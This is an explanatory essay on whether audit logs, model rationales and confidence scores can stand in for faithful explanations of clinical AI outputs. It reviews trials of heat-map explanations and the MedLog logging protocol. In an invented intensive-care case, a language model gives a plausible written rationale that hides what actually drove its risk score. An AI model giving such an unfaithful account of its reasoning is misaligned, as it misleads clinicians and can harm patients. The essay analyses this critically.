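# Whether audit logs, recorded rationales and confidence scores can replace explanations of clinical AI decisions

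## What logs, rationales, confidence scores and explanations each tell

Clinical decision support is software that gives health professionals information or recommendations about a patient's care. Much of the newer software uses machine learning, which means engineers fit a model to past patients' records instead of writing the rules themselves. The model then produces a diagnosis, a risk or a suggested treatment from a new patient's data. A large model can contain millions of numerical weights. People call it a black box because nobody, including its designers, can tell from those weights why it classified one skin lesion as malignant and the next as harmless.

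An explanation is an account of why the system gave this output for this patient, and it can be right or wrong about the system. A black box lacks one, and hospitals and regulators often accept a substitute, such as a log of what the system did, a written rationale, or a score for how confident the system is. How well a substitute works depends on whether someone wants to know what happened, why the system gave this output, how likely the output is to be right, or whether people decide better with the system than without it. A record that establishes what happened may reveal nothing about why the system gave that output.

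### Faithful and plausible explanations

*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) distinguishes models that a person can follow directly, such as decision trees and linear regression, from black boxes, which need a second method to add an explanation afterwards, called a post-hoc explanation. One such method, the heat map (or saliency map), colours the parts of an image that most influenced the output. LIME fits a simple model around a single case and reports which features mattered there. SHAP divides the difference between a patient's prediction and the average prediction among the input features.

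These methods can misdescribe the system they explain. Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated reason reflects what determined the output, while plausibility is how convincing the reason sounds. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, gives an example from criminal justice. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal record. Both correlate with race, so a second model could reproduce most of the predictions from race alone and give race as the reason, although the original never used it. Rudin also argues that an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model, making the original unnecessary. That argument applies to explanations of a whole system, but an explanation of a single output can leave out nearly all of the model and still correctly name the inputs that drove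 that output.

Hildt describes a study in which three neural networks sorted brain scans into stages of dementia, each with more than 82% accuracy. LIME marked partly different brain regions for each network, although a doctor would expect the regions to be much the same. The maps alone don't show whether the networks rely on different tissue or LIME misdescribes them. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) supports such methods but cites a worse result, in which some of them produced reassuring explanations for untrained models.

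### Risk and confidence

A risk score is the estimated chance that a patient has a condition or will develop it. A confidence score is a number indicating how likely an output is to be right. Interfaces usually show both as percentages and often don't make clear which is which.

A model can give two patients the same 50% risk of a complication even though one estimate deserves more confidence than the other. The first patient closely matches thousands of patients in the training records, half of whom had the complication, so 50% is about as good an estimate as anyone could give. The second has hardly any close matches, and a slightly different model would have returned 20% or 80%.

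A patient's risk and the chance that the output is right can be mistaken for each other only when the output is a simple yes or no. If a system outputs "will deteriorate" for every risk above 50%, and its risks are accurate, then its output for a patient with an 82% risk also has an 82% chance of being right. For a patient with a 10% risk, the output is "will not deteriorate" and has a 90% chance of being right.

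"Accurate" here means calibrated, so that of the cases scored 80%, about 80% turn out as predicted. Calibration is a property of groups, and developers usually assess a model on a population. A clinician needs an estimate for one person, and hardly anyone measures how uncertain that estimate is. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025) examines the risk of cancer in patients with an ovarian tumour and finds that individual predictions are very uncertain. The uncertainty comes from the modellers' choices and from differences between patient populations, and larger datasets alone do not remove it. A well-calibrated model can therefore give a patient a very different estimate from an equally defensible model.

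Hospitals use a confidence threshold, a cut-off score, to determine whether the system acts, alerts someone or passes the case to a person. The threshold can be set on risk, to pick out the sickest patients, or on confidence, to pick out the cases the system handles worst. If a screen shows "82%" without a label, the reader has to guess whether the number is for risk or confidence.

### An invented patient

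In this invented case, a language model in an intensive-care unit reads the chart of a 67-year-old woman two days after bowel surgery. At 03:12 it returns a 0.82 risk of circulatory failure (circulation too weak to supply the organs) within eight hours. The unit's threshold is 0.70, so an alert goes to the doctor on duty.

Nobody on the ward knows that the model responded mainly to repeated orders for a lactate test. Lactate rises when tissue runs short of oxygen, and doctors repeat the test when they are worried, so repeat orders were associated with deterioration in the training records. This time, the nurse reordered the test twice because the samples had clotted.

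| Item | What it contains in this case | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Audit log: a time-stamped record of the system's use | Model version, user, patient, the chart data that went in, the output of 0.82, the time the doctor opened the alert and, by noon, the fact that the circulation held | Why those data led to 0.82 |
| Model rationale: text in which a language model states reasons for its answer | "Low blood pressure and rising lactate after abdominal surgery suggest early shock" | The repeat orders, which drove the number |
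| Clinician-recorded reason: what a clinician enters to justify following or overriding an output | "Warm, passing urine, pressure stable on examination. Alert overridden, hourly checks" | Anything about the model |
| Confidence score | 0.60, which the maker defines as the chance that the estimate lies within ten points of the rate in comparable patients | What the doubt is about, and what to check |
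| Faithful explanation | "The two repeat lactate orders raised the risk from 0.35 to 0.82" | How often the model is right, and what the staff did |

An engineer can test the explanation in the last row by deleting the two repeat orders from a copy of the chart and running the model again. If the risk falls to about 0.35, the explanation was right about the system. She can test the rationale in the same way, by raising the recorded blood pressure and checking whether the risk changes. Without such a test, the only support for the rationale is that it sounds plausible, and here it sounds more plausible than the explanation because it reads like a sentence from a textbook. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), which discusses the step-by-step "chain-of-thought" text that language models write, warns that a model can appear to reason without having justified its answer.

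The faithful explanation sounds odd, but its mention of clotted samples gives a doctor a good reason to discount the alert. Doing so would be appropriate reliance, which means following a system when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A doctor who reads the fluent rationale instead may start treatment that the patient does not need. This would be an example of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions.

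Developers can easily mistake trust for appropriate reliance. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes a team building a system that predicts cerebral palsy in infants. The team had assumed it would need SHAP, LIME or heat maps, but settled on a graph of the system's predictions over time. The system then gave a 76% risk for an infant whose risk the clinicians judged to be low. The team concluded that it had found a form of explanation that let clinicians trust the predictions. But trust that survives a disagreement is good only if the system is reliable, and judging that requires knowing whether the system or the clinicians were right about the infant.

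### Who asks for an explanation

The clinician has minutes to decide whether to act on an output. In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* (2025), an interview study about software that reads electrocardiograms, most clinicians had no particular wish to know how an algorithm reached its decision, as long as somebody guaranteed high accuracy. One, already overloaded with information, said "I actually want to know less". Some others wanted explanations, partly to learn an algorithm's weaknesses. The majority's answer depends heavily on the guarantee, but when a clinician disagrees with an output, high average accuracy doesn't settle whether that output is right. Hatherley and colleagues list among the ethical problems of black boxes that someone who cannot see the system's reasons has no rational way to resolve such a disagreement.

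*Patient-Centred Explainability in IVF Outcome Prediction* (2025) studied an online tool that people planning fertility treatment use to estimate their chances. Users wanted to know whether the prediction was valid for someone with their medical condition, and some of their questions were about factors that the model had no input for. A SHAP chart cannot answer those questions, because it shows only how much each of the model's inputs contributed to the prediction.

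The need for an explanation is greater when a patient contests a decision. *“Just” accuracy?* (2022) argues that fair procedure requires an explanation when AI helps to allocate medical resources. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) points out that disputes over ending treatment often arise because the reasons are unclear, especially when a family cannot tell whether doctors think the treatment is useless or are rationing it. A confidence score does not give the family a reason they could dispute.

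Someone investigating harm first needs to know which model version ran, on which data, and who saw the result. *Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2026) defines accountability in these terms, as the degree to which people can trace every decision to a specific model version. An audit log is well suited to recording these facts, and if it keeps the inputs, an engineer can rerun the case and look for the cause. The clinician's recorded reason helps investigators judge the clinician but is of little use in finding a software fault. *Who moved my scan?* (2025) treats explainability as partly a question of liability, and suggests that clinicians who now prefer accuracy may want explanations more as the liability rules change.

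Developers use explanations to find faults. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) notes that engineers want to see a model's inner workings in order to debug it, while clinicians care about the clinical relevance of the output. It describes a model of deaths in intensive care in which a priest's visit was a strong predictor. Some models that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays relied on the letter marking the right side of the film, a shortcut that researchers exposed with post-hoc methods, including heat maps. So a method too rough to trust for one patient can still expose a fault that recurs across many. Rudin warns developers that they now have two models to troubleshoot, the black box and the one that explains it.

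The regulator judges a product and considers individual patients mainly as evidence about it. Two safety standards of Britain's National Health Service, DCB0129 and DCB0160, require a safety case, monitoring after release, and a hazard log, which lists known dangers and the controls against them but does not record use. In *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, Gigiu (2025) observes that neither standard defines what evidence of a model's reasoning should look like. He proposes adding rankings of influential features to the hazard log and monitoring whether explanations drift after release. The proposal is conceptual and uses a simulated sepsis warning system as an example, so it is not yet known whether the extra evidence would catch faults that accuracy monitoring misses.

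### Validation against explanation

Some authors deny that clinicians need explanations of individual outputs. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on the question from a six-year period and found no consensus or trend.

The philosopher Alex John London, a leading sceptic about the need for explanations, set out his case in 2019. Medicine knows little about many of the causes it works with. Doctors prescribe lithium to stabilise mood because trials support its use, although nobody can fully explain why it works. Theory has also misled them. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would prevent breast cancer from returning, until trials showed otherwise. On this view, hospitals should require proof that an AI system works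 for a stated use, as they do for a drug. Choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to follow then means more missed diagnoses. Blackman and Veerapen quote London as saying that any such preference "carries risks to patient health and welfare". *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* extends the argument to generative models, whose users should know that an output can be mistaken, and ideally in which kinds of case. They learn this by measuring performance.

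Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam reached a similar conclusion in 2021 by criticising the explanations themselves. Two of their objections, which Hatherley and colleagues report, are that post-hoc methods only approximate what the model does, and that even a correct account of how a model reached its output does not show that the user should accept it. If so, users need other grounds for accepting an output, and tested performance is the obvious candidate. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* summarises a 2020 talk in which Ghassemi made a related point, that doctors need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, for instance because its training data came from a different population. She would keep explanations for auditing models.

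Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful features, where simple and complex models tend to perform about equally well. Her best-known example, again from criminal justice, is COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting rearrest. It needs more than 130 factors, but a model with three rules about age and past crimes matches its accuracy. An interpretable model also provides its own explanation, which is faithful to what the model computes.

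Much of an intensive-care chart is the kind of data Rudin has in mind, so a hospital could fairly ask the maker of a risk model why it did not try a simpler one. Her case is harder to make for images, where she says interpretability is difficult to define, and harder still for language models. A faithful explanation also does not guarantee that people will use the model well. Ghassemi's talk cited an experiment in which people caught obvious errors less often when they were shown the model's formula than when they were not.

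Hatherley and colleagues make a more modest case for post-hoc explanations. They argue that human experts also give reasons that do not match how they reached a judgement, and medicine relies on those reasons anyway. A simplified, strictly false explanation can still help a user predict what a system will do, and they cite an experiment in which heat maps made radiologists more accurate. The comparison with human experts does not show that it is safe to tolerate more unfaithful reasons, and Hatherley and colleagues accept that explanations can increase automation bias.

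Several replies challenge London's comparison with drugs. Stier (2026), in *Lost in digitalization*, argues that a drug's mechanism stays constant, while an adaptive AI system keeps changing its algorithm after approval. This is a strong objection to relying on a trial of a system that has since changed. It is weaker against a locked model, which stays as it was when tested, though Stier adds that even a locked model may one day draw on new kinds of data.

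Critics in Blackman and Veerapen's review say that AI results do not transfer well between hospitals. In Thailand, poor lighting left many eye photographs ungradable for a model that had surpassed expert ophthalmologists during training. Explaining each output would not have improved the lighting, but a local test would have revealed the problem, so the example supports more validation. *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) reports Boge and Mosig's objection that London underrates the epistemic and moral importance of explanation. They want explanations that people can test and that rest on causal hypotheses, a standard few heat maps would meet.

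Stier's other argument is that experience can show that a system has proved successful for a patient population, but not for a particular patient, because that patient has never before received treatment on the system's advice. He thinks this gap hardly matters when people understand the algorithm, even roughly, but becomes hazardous when they do not. He offers this as a warning and says that it does not rest on empirical evidence.

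The gap between population and patient also exists for drugs and for models that anyone can read. In response to a similar worry, Blackman and Veerapen argue that a clinician can compare the patient's age or ethnicity with the data behind the model, much as she would with a drug trial. That works only for recorded characteristics. It would not have helped the woman with the clotted samples, who could match the training population in every listed respect and still get a misleading score. To catch that, a doctor needs a faithful account of what produced the score. In this case, a merely plausible account would have pointed the doctor to the patient's blood pressure.

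Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, objects on different grounds, arguing that a physician who cannot explain a decision gives less respectful care, even if the results are reliable. Chan would allow black boxes only for patients in desperate situations, or where the physician can independently confirm the output. Better accuracy figures do not resolve this objection, because it concerns what a doctor owes a patient.

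An accurate system also has to be one that people will act on. Hildt describes a model that analysed emergency calls in Copenhagen for signs of cardiac arrest. On recorded calls, it identified more arrests than human dispatchers did, and faster. In a randomised trial, however, dispatchers who received its alerts did not identify significantly more arrests than those who worked without them. The model gave no reasons, and Hildt thinks this may be why dispatchers tended to disregard it, though no study has examined their motives. False alarms may also have led them to disregard it, since the model's alarms were less likely than the dispatchers' own to be real arrests. If that was the cause, an explanation would have helped only by showing dispatchers which alarms to ignore.

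## A trial of explanations for faulty AI predictions

An explanation should at least help clinicians notice when a system is relying on something irrelevant. Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan and her colleagues tested this in a randomised trial published in *JAMA* in 2023. Regulatory guidance had suggested that explanations could limit the harm from biased models, but Jabbour's team thought this was still unproven.

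Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took part in a web-based survey. Each was asked to read nine vignettes, which were short descriptions of real patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure. A vignette gave the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. For each patient, the clinicians judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lasting narrowing of the airways) was present. The first two vignettes had no AI predictions, to set a baseline, the next six included them, and the last included advice from an imaginary colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see the predictions without them.

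Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate standard model, and others came from models the team had trained to be biased. Malcom and Smith describe one biased model that gave any patient aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the university's own account of the trial. The explanations were heat maps on the chest X-ray. For the biased models, they highlighted features irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The researchers thought these maps made the fault obvious and expected clinicians to disregard the predictions.

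Without AI, the clinicians were right in 73% of their assessments. The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, reports how accuracy changed from there:

| Model | Predictions alone | Predictions with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered 2.2 of the 11.3 points that clinicians lost with the biased models, an improvement that was not statistically significant. Even with the maps, clinicians did 13.5 points worse with a biased model than with the standard one. Without explanations, most of the loss came from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed a condition the patient did not have. A model that predicts pneumonia for everyone over 80 would make this mistake more likely.

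A survey only partly reproduces the conditions of a ward, and the participants were younger than average. The vignettes with AI also always followed those without it, so practice or fatigue could have affected the changes from baseline. These limits would not explain the result of comparing the two randomised groups, which is the comparison that bears on explanations. More seriously, the trial tested only one form of explanation, on clinicians who make treatment decisions. The researchers acknowledged that other clinicians might have understood the maps better. Researchers have since tried other formats, often with specialists whose job is to read medical images.

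### What a heat map leaves the reader to infer

The heat map for the biased pneumonia model correctly highlighted the bones, where the model got its information. But it helped a clinician with only the first of several steps she had to take before she had a reason to discount the prediction for her patient. She first had to see that the colour lay over bone and not lung. She then had to work out that the relevant property was low bone density and not, for example, a fracture, because the colour marks only an area. Finally, she had to connect low density with old age and suspect that the model was treating age as a sign of pneumonia.

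She also saw AI predictions in at most six cases, too few for her to notice a recurring fault of the kind heat maps exposed in the COVID-19 models.

The problem is worse when the highlighted area looks sensible. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser et al., 2024) calls this the interpretability gap. Suppose a system classifies a mole as melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and the heat map highlights its lower left part. The dermatologist looks there, finds a suspicious feature and assumes that the system used it. But the same area might include a ruler or a surgeon's skin marking, which can correlate with melanoma in the training images. The map would look the same whichever the system had used. The dermatologist has in effect supplied the reason herself, and the map seems to confirm it. If the area contains nothing relevant,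 she can't tell what the system responded to.

Clinicians may not examine an explanation more closely when they most need to. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran and colleagues, 2024) studied physicians in a simulated intensive-care unit with six patients who had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physicians examined a mannequin, prescribed fluids and drugs to raise blood pressure, and received AI advice that was sometimes unsafe. According to the systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), they paid no more attention to the explanations when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

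The same review describes an experiment in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Heat maps, with or without numerical attributes, did not reduce the radiologists' over-reliance on wrong AI suggestions. The experimenters had designed these explanations by hand, so the flaws of post-hoc algorithms cannot account for the result, and even a perfectly faithful heat map might not have helped.

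Other formats can expose errors that a map of one area misses, although they also have limitations. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026) reports interviews with radiologists about a system that grades how far a cancer has spread. One type of explanation let them verify individual lesions and catch local mistakes, but not check how the system got from the lesions to a stage. A more abstract type lowered their confidence when it revealed errors in the overall decision, but they found it hard to interpret and not very useful. They trusted a third type most, which followed clinical reasoning.

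### Separating the explanation from the prediction

The review by Ud Din and colleagues seems much more encouraging than the Michigan trial. It covers 51 studies, published up to November 2025, of explanations for AI in medical imaging. Of the 33 that explicitly measured trust or confidence, 24 found an increase. Of the 34 that measured diagnostic decisions, 23 found an improvement, six had mixed results, four found no change and one found a decline.

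The explanations may not account for all of this gain. Studies were eligible for the review if they compared explained AI with either unexplained AI or no AI. When the comparison is with no AI, clinicians using the AI receive a prediction and an explanation together, so the prediction alone might have produced the whole gain.

In an experiment by Jin and colleagues, which the review rates as having a low risk of bias, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans, first alone, then with an AI prediction, and finally with a heat map as well. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with both. Accuracy therefore rose by 5.2 points before the surgeons saw an explanation, and the further rise of 0.8 points was not statistically significant. Of the decisions that the explanations prompted the surgeons to change, 31% were changes for the worse or otherwise incorrect.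 Ud Din and colleagues nevertheless give the full rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as an example of a positive effect. The figure of 23 out of 34 is therefore weak evidence about explanations, but reasonable evidence that explained AI often helps.

Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, come closer to isolating the effect of explanations. Their review includes only studies with at least 30 clinicians and extends beyond imaging. Thirteen of the studies measured whether explanations changed how well clinicians performed with AI. Five found an improvement, six found no effect, and two found that clinicians did worse than with unexplained AI. The two reviews cover different studies, so the difference in what they compared doesn't explain the whole gap between 23 out of 34 and five out of 13. But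 the smaller proportion is the better guide to what an explanation adds, because it comes from comparing AI with and without explanations.

A study also needs cases in which the AI is wrong. If a system is nearly always right, anything that makes clinicians agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, including an explanation that is merely persuasive. Agreeing more often lowers accuracy only when the system is wrong, but the drop can be very large. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% of the time when it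 was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

Only six of the 51 imaging studies explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from errors like these. Two found that they did, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, ten clinicians complied with the system 86% of the time, even though the researchers had deliberately included misclassified cases. In the other, 28 clinicians assessing breast cancer became less accurate as the explanations became more detailed. In the study with mixed results, six clinicians' confidence rose for wrong predictions as well as right ones.

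These samples are too small to support firm conclusions, and they are fairly typical. Thirty-three of the 51 studies involved ten or fewer clinicians, and the reviewers judged most of the studies to be at high risk of bias. The study with the largest sample, 118 people who were not medical experts, compared heat maps with counterfactual explanations, which are altered images that show what would have changed the output. Participants trusted the counterfactuals more and understood them better, but the study does not show whether specialists would react the same way.

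The larger studies in Jackson and colleagues' review also had mixed results when the AI's advice was wrong. In three, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept the advice. In two, clinicians trusted the AI less after seeing its explanation, which is the effect a useful explanation should have.

### Confidence without accuracy

The melanoma study by Chanda and colleagues is a good test of whether better explanations solve the problem, because the researchers built their system to close the gap they had identified. The system named features that dermatologists already use, such as grey patterns or an off-centre area without structure, and outlined where each one appeared. Dermatologists could therefore see which features the system reported as well as where.

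Clinicians in the study diagnosed images of melanomas and harmless moles in three phases: first alone, then with the system's diagnoses, and then with both the diagnoses and explanations. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas and the share of harmless moles they got right, rose from 66.2% to 72.3% when they received the diagnoses. Adding explanations raised it further to 73.2%, but this increase could easily be due to chance (P = 0.34). Yet the explanations raised the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the system by about 18%.

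When the system was wrong, clinicians agreed with it in 63% of cases without explanations and 67.9% with them. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 10.9, so the study does not show that explanations increased over-reliance, but does not rule it out. Clinicians became more confident in their diagnoses but not measurably more accurate. This could matter if more confident doctors are less likely to ask a colleague or order a biopsy, which the study did not test.

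When clinicians and the system agreed on a diagnosis, trust was very slightly higher if the system's features overlapped with those the clinicians had chosen. Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, found something similar among Danish psychologists, who considered explanations more trustworthy when they set out evidence for and against a prediction, much as a clinician would. This is a preference for plausible explanations, which are not necessarily faithful to the model's reasoning. The psychologists seem to have known that explanations were not enough, since they also asked for continuing data on the model's performance.

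Explanations do not reliably increase trust. Rosenbacke and colleagues reviewed seven imaging studies in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (2024). They found that explanations increased trust in four, had little or no effect in two, and had an unclear effect in one. In one of the four, researchers asked 295 physicians in Taiwan whether explanations made them trust an algorithm more. This measures the physicians' opinion of explanations, not what they do when an algorithm is wrong.

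Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, found 57 studies that measured trust, 41 of them mainly by asking people to report it. Self-reports of understanding can also be misleading. In one of the imaging studies, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they had understood an AI system's outputs.

Strong and colleagues also looked at 53 studies of explanations or displays of uncertainty. Thirty-eight reported that these made outputs easier to interpret or diagnoses more accurate, while 22 reported that some formats added mental effort or led to over-reliance. These counts add up to 60, so at least seven studies reported both benefits and drawbacks. A single outcome is therefore not enough to classify an explanation as good or bad.

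### Studies in which explanations improved decisions

A follow-up to the melanoma study did find better accuracy. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose 16 images each, first with the system's diagnoses and later with explanations added. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (P = 0.013). The researchers suggest that the result differed from the earlier one because the system was more accurate, the dermatologists no longer had to rate their confidence and trust, and the screen showed only the explanation in which the system was most confident. The earlier version had displayed every feature it detected, including doubtful ones.

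The improvement amounts to less than half an image per dermatologist. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Some of the gain may have come from seeing the images a second time, when the explanations appeared. The researchers think this unlikely, because studies of radiology images suggest that doctors remember such images poorly. But the trial had no group that saw the images twice without explanations, so it is hard to be certain. The overall gain also does not show whether the dermatologists became better at rejecting wrong diagnoses.

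*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence in favour of heat maps. Radiologists looked for lung lesions, small abnormal spots, on 50 chest X-rays. All saw the same AI score for each image, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heat map. The group with heat maps performed 4.7 percentage points better (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3). Both groups had the score and each radiologist saw an image only once, so neither the prediction nor a second look can explain the difference.

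The AI also made real mistakes. Judging from its detection rate and balanced accuracy, it missed two of the seven X-rays with lesions and raised three false alarms among the other 43. The researchers had predicted that heat maps would help people follow the system when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. Hatherley and colleagues' *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* cites the experiment as evidence that a heat map can help users tell correct outputs from incorrect ones, even if it cannot reliably reveal that a system depends on an irrelevant cue.

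This distinction does much to reconcile the experiment with the Michigan trial. A lung lesion has a location, so a heat map gives the radiologist a spot to check. If the spot is a normal blood vessel, she can reject the alarm without knowing anything about the model. But a patch of colour over the spine or ribs does not settle whether an 80-year-old with several possible diagnoses has pneumonia. The readers also differed, since the experiment used radiologists, who interpret X-rays all day, and the trial used hospital generalists. No experiment has varied the task and the readers separately, so it is not clear which mattered more.

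The two imaging studies that found a safety benefit instead made clinicians compare alternatives. In one, 16 clinicians saw similar past cases in place of a heat map over the current image, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In the other, ten clinicians used a "judicial" protocol that showed them evidence for and against a diagnosis. They were more accurate than when they saw a single prediction, and their trust matched the system's reliability more closely. Ud Din and colleagues think such formats work because they require active comparison, whereas a reader can take in a heat map passively. This hypothesis is sensible, but 26 clinicians are too few to establish it.

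Evidence from routine care is scarcer still. An emergency department gave 45 physicians accurate AI predictions with heat maps for COVID-19 pneumonia, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. A later three-centre study reported that real-time explained AI significantly improved the diagnosis of narrowed neck arteries. Ud Din and colleagues found almost no evidence on whether explanations improved patient outcomes. The gap extends beyond explanations. *From algorithm performance to clinical value in AI-assisted skin cancer diagnostics* (Ocker-Serger, Livingstone and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies that looked beyond technical performance, and only one directly observed a change in how doctors managed their patients. In that study, AI assistance reduced the removal of harmless moles by 19.2%, with no melanomas missed.

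## MedLog, a protocol for recording each use of a clinical model

Clinicians in the Michigan trial each saw too few AI predictions to notice a recurring fault, but a hospital that runs the same model on thousands of patients could notice one if someone recorded the model's inputs, its outputs and what happened next. Hospitals have no standard way to record this. Ayush Noori of Harvard Medical School and colleagues proposed one, called MedLog, in *A global log for medical AI* in October 2025. They modelled it on syslog, a common format in which computers on a network report events to a central log. They have since revised the proposal. Zitnik Lab's *MedLog* (2026), an announcement from the Harvard group that leads the project, describes four pilots in the US, Switzerland and Vietnam.

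### How MedLog builds a record

MedLog creates a record each time software calls a model, whether the output goes to a person, to another algorithm or straight into an automated process. A record has nine fields. For the invented intensive-care patient whose lactate samples had clotted, they would contain roughly the following:

| Field | Contents in the invented case |
|---|---|
| Header | The time, 03:12, and the version of the protocol |
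| Model | The model's name and version |
| User | The doctor on duty |
| Target | The patient |
| Inputs | Her chart data, including the two repeat lactate orders |
| Artifacts | Material from inside the system, such as the confidence score of 0.60 |
| Outputs | The risk of 0.82 and the alert |
| Outcomes | The fact, known by noon, that her circulation held |
| Feedback | The doctor's reason for overriding the alert |

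The nine fields of a MedLog record can't all be filled in when the model runs, so Zitnik Lab's *MedLog API Specification (0.0.1)*, the technical description for programmers, divides the record into successive messages. The first message must give the time, model, user, patient and inputs. Each later message adds an artifact, an output shown to a person, an outcome or a piece of feedback. Every message has its own identifier. It can also carry a second identifier, shared by all messages from the same run, and a third that points to the earlier message it expands on.

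The messages are write-once. When the outcome arrives at noon, the software adds a new message and leaves the 03:12 entry unchanged, so an investigator can see whether the doctor gave her reason before or after anyone knew the outcome. The weak point is the linking between messages, because this early version of the specification requires only the message's own identifier and makes the other two optional. An installation that omits them could store an outcome that nobody can match to a prediction.

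MedLog differs from two kinds of documentation that hospitals may already have. A model card is a developer's general description of a model, covering its purpose, training data and test results, and is the same for every patient. An ordinary health-record audit log lists which staff member opened or changed which chart, and when. In the invented case, this log would show that the doctor opened the chart, but not which model had run or that it had returned 0.82.

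MedLog's artifacts field holds any explanations the system produces, along with a language model's reasoning text, uncertainty estimates and heat maps. The field is optional. A hospital with few resources can start with only the header, model and outputs, and add the rest later. MedLog doesn't generate explanations or check them, so if the written rationale for the woman's alert leaves out the repeat orders, the log stores the misleading rationale as written.

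### Alarms in a Bern intensive-care unit

The most detailed pilot took place at the University Hospital of Bern, where the BEACON system predicts circulatory or respiratory failure. *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure* (Hyland, Faltys and colleagues, 2019) described the model that BEACON's circulatory part was developed from. Circulatory failure here means a lactate level above 2 mmol/L and either low blood pressure or the use of drugs to support the circulation. BEACON recalculates each patient's risk every five minutes and raises an alarm when the risk crosses a threshold. It then suppresses further alarms for a while so that staff do not get the same warning every five minutes.

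Over three months, the hospital collected 223,840 MedLog records from 212 admissions, or about three and a half days of predictions per patient. Each record included the predicted risks, any alarm, BEACON's own scores for the importance of each variable, and pointers to the chart data the model used.

Counting the alarms showed that 16.5% came within the first hour after admission, when staff are usually at the bedside anyway. The team responded with an abstention rule that silences the system at the start of a stay. They could decide that these early alarms were a nuisance without knowing why the model raised so many. However, Hyland and colleagues found in their own tests that the model caught more than 95% of circulatory failures in the first eight hours of a stay, but only around 83% after the first day. Some of the alarms that the rule silences may therefore be correct, and the hospital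 would have to follow those patients' outcomes to find out.

The team also compared the AUROC across groups of patients. This is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen case that ends in failure than to one that does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For circulatory failure, the AUROC was 0.87 for men and 0.81 for women. For respiratory failure, it fell from 0.97 in patients under 50 to 0.82 in those aged 65 or over.

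An automatic monitor briefly signalled a much wider gap between the sexes in early February 2026, but the team attributed this to the small number of patients in each 18-day window. The hospital can use the overall gaps to decide where to investigate, but the gaps do not show whether the model handles some patients' data badly or whether those patients' illnesses would have been harder for any model to predict.

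### Risk scores and ageing blood tests

The most worrying finding from Bern is that the model predicted lower risks when the patient's last lactate result was old, even in the eight hours before a circulatory failure, when a good model should return high risks. The team sorted the records from those hours by the age of the lactate result. The average predicted risk was 0.18 with a recent result and 0.01 with the oldest results. A doctor who saw a score fall because the data had gone stale could mistake the change for a recovery.

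The team concluded that the model partly treats a recent test as a sign that doctors are worried, much as the model in the invented case did with repeat orders. This is plausible because sicker patients get more tests. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic services and found that those in a severely ill class had about five times as many days with laboratory results as the healthiest. A model trained on such data can learn to treat a lack of recent tests as a sign that nobody is worried about the patient.

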